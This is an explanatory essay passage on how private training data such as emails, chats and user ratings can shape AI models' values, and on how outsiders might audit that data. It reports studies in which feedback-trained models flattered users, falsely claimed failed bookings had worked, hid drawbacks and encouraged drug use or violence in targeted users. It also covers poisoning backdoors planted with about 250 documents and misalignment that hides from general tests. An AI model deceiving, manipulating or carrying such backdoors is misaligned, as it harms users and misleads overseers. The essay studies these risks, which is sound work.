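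A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless tickets could also end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, with no harmful examples, raised the rate of harmful answers from 11.7% to 21.3% in one 7-billion-parameter model and from 2.4% to 4.7% in another.

### Reading about AI

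A model can also learn how to behave from descriptions of systems like itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only what the training text said about AI. They then tested each model on thousands of scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned. For example, a model might choose between designing a successor that follows its developers' goals and one that preserves the model's own goals.

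The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Adding invented documents in which AI systems behave badly, about 1% of the training text, raised this to 51%. Adding documents in which they behave well instead cut it to 9%. Because the extra documents closely matched the test scenarios, the researchers also tested the models on questions for which they had written no documents. On those questions, the good examples still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, while the bad ones made no difference.

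Unlike these documents, most emails are not about AI. But colleagues do now write to each other about AI assistants' mistakes, such as a made-up invoice number, and user conversations are almost entirely records of how an AI system behaves. A developer that pretrained on old chats would show its next model how earlier ones behaved, including their flattery and mistakes. Whether that shifts a model's choices the way the invented documents did is untested. Two-option questions are also a crude measure, and Tice and colleagues warn that their models are far behind the best ones.

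The source of the text matters much less when a developer uses an inbox only as a training environment. Corbitt's email assistant, described earlier, searched the mail of Enron, a company notorious for fraud, but nobody rewarded it for acting like Enron's staff. If the assistant learned a value from its scoring, it learned to admit ignorance rather than guess, and that came from the people who wrote the scoring rules.

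### Learning to please

Ratings affect values more directly, because training uses them to determine which behaviour to reinforce. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company started withdrawing it four days later.

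That update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. That assessment is early, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

OpenAI also failed to catch the problem before release, because its release process had no test for sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, and the other tests looked good. The company released it even though some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. User approval was part of both the training and the evidence that the training had worked.

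Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already shown how far this could go. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, which were themselves language models. The model began with safety training and behaved well in nearly every case. Within a few rounds it had changed:

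| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model came to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful urge | Encourage it, including drug use and violence |
| Booking a trip when the software fails | Not hearing about the error | Claim the booking had worked, or discourage the trip |
| Deciding whether to try something risky | A pleasant experience soon afterwards | Leave out the drawbacks |
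| Asking about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

In a second version of the personal-problem experiment, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful support. The model used cues in the users' background descriptions to identify them, and it encouraged harmful behaviour in those users while responding properly to the rest. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when the GPT-4o update came out, and 2% of those would be 10 million people.

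The usual remedies worked badly. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the false claims about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of travelling.

The study's main weakness is that it used simulated users instead of real people. The researchers told these users what to reward, and admit that the risky-choice setup was unrealistic. People who confide in a chatbot may punish bad advice more often than the simulation assumed, but the 2% result requires only a small minority who don't punish it.

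### When the model cannot see who wants what

Williams and colleagues gave their model clues about each user, while Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens without them. They used a published method for training empathetic chatbots, in which about a quarter of the simulated users secretly hope the chatbot will tell them they weren't to blame. They varied that share from 0% to 50% and kept it hidden from the model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly and other members vote. Voters had judged half of the posters to be in the wrong.

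The original model told 34% of the posters at fault that they weren't. Training with no validation-seekers left this almost unchanged, and every extra 10 percentage points of them added 3 to 4 points. The model might have become worse at recognising fault, or it might simply have excused people more readily. To separate the two, let *H* be the share of blameless posters the model sides with, *F* the share of posters at fault it sides with, and z a function that turns a share into a position on a bell curve:

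*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here *d*′ measures how well the model tells the groups apart, and *c* measures its threshold for siding with a poster. The original model sided with 61% of blameless posters and 34% of those at fault, so *d*′ was about 0.69 and *c* about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers to 50% lowered *c* by about 0.46 and left *d*′ slightly higher, which implies that the model sided with roughly 79% of blameless posters and 49% of those at fault. It sided with more posters in both groups but was no worse at telling the groups apart.

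Asking for honesty hardly helped. The rise was 11 points for posters who wrote that they wanted to know if they were in the wrong and 13 points for those who asked for nothing. Standard sycophancy tests did not detect the change here either.

When Zhang and colleagues told the model during training what each user wanted, it sided with users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with everyone else. This matches the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. A chatbot that remembers a lot about its users is presumably closer to a model that is told what each user wants than a chatbot that starts each conversation fresh.

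The result comes mostly from one small model and one set of simulated users. However, five of the six usable empathetic chatbots released by other teams also sided more often with people who were at fault and had asked for honesty.

Private ratings aren't the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of 11 models, which affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases, and found that the preference datasets used in training reward this. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that the flattery starts in people's preferences and that training then amplifies it. Paid raters therefore wouldn't solve the problem, but a model usually knows nothing about the individual rater, which makes it harder to target one. The RLHF paper also notes that developers can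 penalise agreement directly if they can detect it reliably.

### Planted messages

Anyone whose words reach the training data can try to influence the model. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding a fixed number of malicious documents to each dataset.

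About 250 planted documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest dataset. Earlier work had assumed an attacker would need 0.1%, or roughly 155,000 documents.

The planted behaviour was a backdoor, which appears only when a particular phrase is present. In the main experiments, the phrase made a model produce gibberish, which is not much like a value, and Anthropic cautions that the result covers simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviour. A smaller experiment tested something closer to a value. The team fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests when the phrase was present, and success again depended mainly on the number of planted examples rather than their proportion. Nobody has shown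 that a few hundred documents could give a large model a new priority that holds across ordinary situations.

Chatbot conversations seem to be the private data most exposed to tampering, because anyone with an account can add to them continually and expect a developer to use them. Old archives are harder to target. A customer who emailed Spirit in 2019 could not have known that an AI developer would buy the message, although people who write to companies today can guess that this might happen. Contractors who supply training examples could also tamper with them, a route that Souly and colleagues say researchers have studied less.

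Spot checks offer little protection against malicious emails in the training data. If 250 of 100 million emails were malicious, a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing one. Software that looks for odd clusters of similar messages should do better, and so should limits on how much any one account can contribute.

### Whose habits?

Developers can end up with a skewed sample even without an attacker, because they train on the chats of people who didn't refuse and buy archives from companies that had a reason to sell.

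Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 250 want validation. If half of the other 750 opt out of training and none of the 250 do, the people who want validation make up 25% of users but supply 40% of the data. At the rate Zhang and colleagues measured, that would add about 5 percentage points to how often the model excuses people who are in the wrong. The change would also affect the people who opted out, because opting out only keeps their own messages out of the training data. The bias could equally run the other way, since people who confide in a chatbot have good reason to opt out. Nobody outside the companies knows which happens.

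Hu and colleagues found a similar sensitivity in simulated conversations, where 10% biased users were enough to make a model markedly less honest. Both studies support Zhang and colleagues' recommendation that developers report the make-up of their user data as they would any other training choice.

The evidence about failed companies is thinner still, because nobody has compared the conduct in their records with that in healthy firms' records. A firm in its last months may stall suppliers, promise refunds it can't pay and lose its most careful staff, and its archive would record all of it. But startups also fail because a good product found too few buyers, and most of an airline's email is about rosters and spare parts. A stronger reason for concern is that the workplaces that shape what a model learns as normal conduct may be unrepresentative, because successful companies have less need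 to sell their records and business accounts are mostly exempt from training.

### The case for using it anyway

Real conversations show developers harms that their tests miss. OpenAI said it learned from the withdrawn update how many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. This is a good reason to study conversations, but a weaker reason to reward whatever gets a thumbs-up, because the ratings in that episode favored the wrong behavior. A developer can look for signs of harm in chats and build tests from them without using the ratings as a reward.

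Private records might even improve a model's values. Tice and colleagues found that filtering out discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, and that adding good examples reduced them far more. Those examples often showed an AI system considering the wrong option and rejecting it. Workplace records contain similar examples from people, such as an engineer reporting her own mistake before anyone notices. But someone would have to find those messages among millions of routine ones, and the experiment used text written for the purpose rather than real messages.

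The other main reply, which has some strong support, is that later training can override what a model learned earlier. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code. Only 0.1% of its answers were then misaligned. Training it on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well. Filtering out harmful examples also helps. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) shows that some harmful examples do much more damage than others and that developers can estimate which, although the worst examples differ from model to model.

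But later training often only partly overrides earlier training. After identical post-training, the model that Tice and colleagues had pretrained with good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. (The model that had read extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, which the researchers can't fully explain.) In the poisoning experiments, further clean training weakened the backdoor only gradually. Tice and colleagues also found that the same kind of text changed a base model more when it came near the end of training. Developers use much of their private data in post-training, which comes last.

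Later training can also hide a problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained models on 6,000 recipes in which only the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient. The models gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but they gave some when the question contained cues related to the harmful recipes. By analogy, a model trained on one company's dishonest debt-collection emails, along with a lot of decent correspondence, could pass every general test and still mislead people who owe money. Its developer would have to test it on debt collection to find out, and an outsider who didn't know about the emails would have no reason to run that test.

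## Can anyone outside the company check what a model learned from?

Outsiders rarely know whose emails or chats a model trained on. If they could read the training data, they could trace a strange answer to text that may have caused it, look for harmful or planted documents, and check that a developer had left out what it promised to. They can already do this for a few models whose developers publish their data.

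### Tracing an answer to its source

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the data its OLMo models train on. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds passages from a model's answer in that data. For a model with 32 billion parameters, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training examples.

The tool uses an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it, much as a dictionary groups words with the same opening letters. To find a phrase, the software looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Narrowing 4.6 trillion positions to one takes about 42 steps. When a user asks where an answer came from, the tool works like this:

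1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data.
2. It keeps the most unusual ones, which it identifies by multiplying together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch. From an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' test, it keeps at most 23.
3. It fetches up to ten documents containing each stretch and ranks them by how well they match the whole conversation.

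The tool takes about four and a half seconds. In one example, a model wrote a Tolkien-style story, and the tool found the line "I'm going on an adventure" in fan fiction about hobbits.

Exact matching is much less useful for explaining a model's values, which show up in its choices rather than in particular phrases. The GPT-4o model that suggested robbing a bank had been fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars. Searching the training data for its words would probably turn up crime stories and miss the car advice that changed its behaviour. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that a document caused an answer. The matches can also be only loosely relevant. A language model judging relevance from 0 to 3 gave the top-ranked document an average of 1.82. Other methods estimate how much each document influenced an answer, but they take too much computation to run on trillions of tokens.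 To be confident that the suspect documents mattered, an investigator would have to retrain the model without them.

Searching works better for planted text. The 250 malicious documents in the poisoning experiments shared a trigger phrase, so an auditor with the full data could look for odd phrases that recur in otherwise unrelated documents. Someone with access only to the model would have to guess the phrase.

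Searching the data also helps to check a promise. If Priya's firm had forbidden training on its email, finding her sentence about Hallam's prices in the data would be strong evidence of a breach. Failing to find it would prove less, because de-identification changes the text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a similar problem with code. When the researchers renamed the variables in passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored roughly 30 to 45 points below another method on how highly it ranked the true source. Each new name broke the passage into short fragments that many other files also contained. Replacing Dana with "Employee 2231" would break up an email in the same way, so an auditor of a cleaned archive would need a search that allows for changed words.

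### What changes when the data is private

Google can't publish Spirit's emails for anyone to search, because it agreed to keep them confidential and because publication would harm the staff whom the agreement is meant to protect. Even though OLMo's training data is already public, Liu and colleagues warn that their tracing tool could make personal information in it easier to find. Any developer can still run such a tool on its own private training data, but outsiders are left with membership inference, which rarely works on large models.

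The records that outsiders have most reason to check are often the most harmful to reveal. A company could let outsiders search its training data without showing them any documents, by reporting only how many times a phrase appears. But Hallam's competitor could then search for the opening of Priya's email followed by "at £3.09 a unit", "at £3.10 a unit" and so on, and see which version got a hit. The company could hide any count below, say, 100, but that would also hide an email that appears once or a small set of planted documents.

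Companies can overstate this conflict, however. A developer can list the archives it has bought without naming any employees, so keeping the list secret protects its commercial position more than anyone's privacy.

Privacy protections can also prevent a developer from checking its own data. Suppose a few hundred messages in a purchased archive mislead customers. If the cleaning firm has cut the links between records, the developer can't tell whether the messages came from one manager or a whole department. When a model trains on people's phones, a company that sees only the combined adjustments can't identify which phone supplied malicious text. Under a zero-retention contract, the company keeps none of a customer's prompts or replies, so it has no conversations to review when something goes wrong.

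### The dispute over 30 days of business data

Zero retention became a source of conflict in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company required business customers, even those used to zero retention, to let it keep their traffic on these models for 30 days. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the company promised to use the data only for safety, not for training. Some customers still objected. According to Techzine, Anthropic had expected resistance and seen a commercial risk if its competitors kept no data.

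Anthropic explains in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that checking each conversation and then discarding it isn't enough, because serious misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts. An intruder with a stolen password might ask for a map of a company's network in one session and a script for logging in to its servers in another, and each request could pass for ordinary IT work.

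Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was testing a system that it said could detect misuse across related interactions without retaining customers' data. OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal.

On 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement for its rule. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the traffic and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything. The company planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn, and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready. By its own reasoning, Anthropic would be less able to detect misuse spread over several accounts in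 the meantime.

The new arrangement should work well against a thief using a customer's account. It looks weaker when the customer misuses the model, because the warnings go to the customer.

Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission, and that it didn't introduce the 30-day rule to train on that data. Outsiders can't confirm this by reading the training data. But a company can't train on logs it never held, so storing them with the customer is a rare case in which more privacy also makes a developer's claim easier to check.

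### What the EU makes developers publish

For people who aren't customers, the main source of information is the summary of training content that the EU's AI Act requires. Developers have to fill in a form that the Commission published in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Its entries on private data ask for little:

- **Purchased data.** If a developer licenses data from the rights holders, it need only say so and give the type, such as text or images. It has to name private datasets from other third parties only if they are already publicly known. Otherwise, a general description is enough.
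- **User data.** The developer says whether it trained on people's interactions with the model or with its other products, and describes those products. Data that customers supply to fine-tune a model for a specific purpose doesn't count.

The rule on purchased data mostly reveals what people already know. Spirit's archive is publicly known because a court had to approve the sale, so Google might have to name it in a future summary, while the buyer of a failed startup's Slack history could leave it out. Even Google may be able to avoid naming the archive. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) has a separate catch-all entry for datasets that Google "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations", which could arguably include an airline's email.

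The form also leaves out the mix of sources. The mix matters for a model's values. Tice and colleagues found that changing about 1% of the training text could shift a model's choices. Someone reading a summary can't tell whether private records made up 0.01% of the data or 10%.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the Commission says it won't check whether a developer used specific content. It supervises how developers fill in the form, which gives little help to a worker who suspects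 that a model was trained on her emails.

### Five summaries compared

The largest developers were slow to publish summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI in a January 2026 search. It did find a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the form but lacked the section on user data. By December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by Blankvoort and Pandit's research group, the AI Accountability Lab, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none.

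The table covers Google's summary and four others: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) and Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Muse Spark. The Lab assigned the grades, which are listed with transparency first and usefulness second.

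| Model | Private datasets from third parties | User data | Other sources close to workplace records | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | "A diverse set of domains and contexts" | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | Examples of office work that professionals created | C+, D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | "Diverse domains and content types" | Chats and coding sessions, from people who allowed it or sent feedback | Anthropic employees' use of internal models | C, D+ |
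| Grok 4.5 | Licensed images, custom datasets and others | Conversations with Grok | "Anonymized Cursor workflow data", used for the 4.6 update | C, C |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Educational materials, scientific reasoning, mathematics | Chats with Gemini apps and data from other products | Data from Google's business operations or workforce | C+, C |
| Muse Spark | The same sentence Meta used to describe its text, images and audio | Facebook and Instagram | None | C, D+ |

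None of the five mentions purchased emails or office chats. AI laboratories have reportedly been buying them, so the omission might mean that these models didn't use any, or that "diverse domains" covers them. xAI is the most specific about work data because it mentions Cursor, a tool that programmers use on their employers' code. Anthropic used to be slightly more specific. Its *Model Training Notice*, which it has since replaced, mentioned "non-public datasets obtained from businesses".

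Companies also answer the same question differently. OpenAI ticked "No" when asked whether it had trained GPT-6 Astra on user interactions with that model, and "Yes" when asked about interactions with its other products. Anthropic ticked "Yes" to both. OpenAI presumably meant that the public couldn't have used GPT-6 Astra before its release, but someone who read only the first answer could conclude that OpenAI hadn't trained on their chats.

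The form has still produced some information. Google's EU summary confirms that the company trains on Gemini chats. But when Stanford University researchers asked Google how it acquired its data, the company replied that it used "most of these industry methods" and scored zero on that question, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*.

The Lab's grades are useful for comparing large developers but less fair across the whole market. Its researchers scored each summary on up to 242 points, such as whether an entry was clear and complete, and skipped questions that didn't apply. Apertus, a Swiss model trained on public datasets, earned an A and an A+, but its developers had far less to explain than OpenAI did. A good grade also doesn't mean the answers are true. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that all the figures come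 from the companies and that nobody has audited them.

### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its central requirement, as quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), is a "high-level summary" of the datasets that addresses at least twelve listed topics. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic responded with broad descriptions that didn't identify particular datasets. Meta says on its training data page that "some datasets are purchased or licensed from third parties", but a former employee of one of those third parties couldn't tell from this statement whether that company's data was used.

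xAI sued to block the law days before it took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that datasets are valuable because they are secret. Its claims rest on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, which protect free speech, property and due process, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) explains.

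On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law, AB 2013, because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI appealed. California replied that the law makes developers disclose facts that help consumers choose a product, which is "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). In support of the state, 28 scholars and civil society groups joined the Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). CAIDP, an American policy group, expected a ruling later in 2026, according to its background page *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

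xAI has a point about detailed lists. If it had to name every company whose records it bought, rivals could approach the same sellers. But California asks for a high-level summary, and xAI's own European summary mentions the Cursor data without describing it in enough detail for anyone to copy. That makes it harder to believe that a summary at this level would destroy a trade secret.

### Checking in confidence

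Without reading everybody's messages, outsiders could learn more than these summaries reveal. They could use each available method to answer a different question about a model's values.

Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, analyses conversations without showing them to the company's staff. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar descriptions, the model summarises each group, and the system drops groups that involve too few people. Anthropic said it had used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke its rules.

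The same method could show outsiders how often users reward a chatbot for excusing them, and so whether the ratings favour flattery. It wouldn't show how much those ratings had changed the model. Because the method drops small groups, it would also miss a few accounts planting text. If the model that writes the descriptions is sycophantic, it might describe flattery as support. Outsiders would still depend on the company to run the system and publish the results.

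An independent assessor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can read a sample of the original text. Suppose 1% of a company's messages to customers are misleading. In a random sample of 2,000, the assessor would find about 20 misleading messages, and usually between 11 and 29. That is accurate enough to report that "roughly 1% of messages mislead customers" without quoting anyone. The sample wouldn't show how the misleading messages affect a model, and it would probably miss planted messages. The assessor in the Spirit sale has the narrower job of checking whether the records identify people, not what a model might learn from them.

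The assessor's independence matters too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack independent audits, though it credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits.

In a secure facility, auditors could search all the data on the developer's computers and take away only their conclusions. Cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle. OLMoTrace ran on one machine with 40 terabytes of storage. At the same storage per token, an index of Spirit's roughly 30 billion tokens of messages would take about 260 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Auditors could trace suspicious phrases, look for planted text and check whether the developer had left out the data it promised to exclude. They would still need retraining experiments to show that anything they found had changed the model's values.

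Lawsuits have already led to outside inspections of training data. In 2024 OpenAI let lawyers for The New York Times search its training data on machines that the company provided. The lawyers later told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their search results, apparently by accident. An auditor who depends on the developer's computers needs to keep copies of their notes elsewhere.

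Auditors also need to know that the data they inspect is the data that trained the model. Signed records can help. Each supplier computes and signs a fingerprint of its files, a short code that changes if anybody alters a single character. The developer adds the fingerprints to a list and publishes a fingerprint of the whole list before training starts. Years later, an auditor can check that nobody has changed the list or the files. But the auditor can't rule out that the developer also trained on something it never listed, and the records don't describe how the people in the emails behaved.

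Testing the model's behaviour requires no private data, and it is the only one of these methods that measures values directly. But these tests can't show where a bad habit came from, and they can miss habits that appear only in particular situations. Even a bare list of training sources would help testers find those habits, because they would know which trades to write scenarios about.
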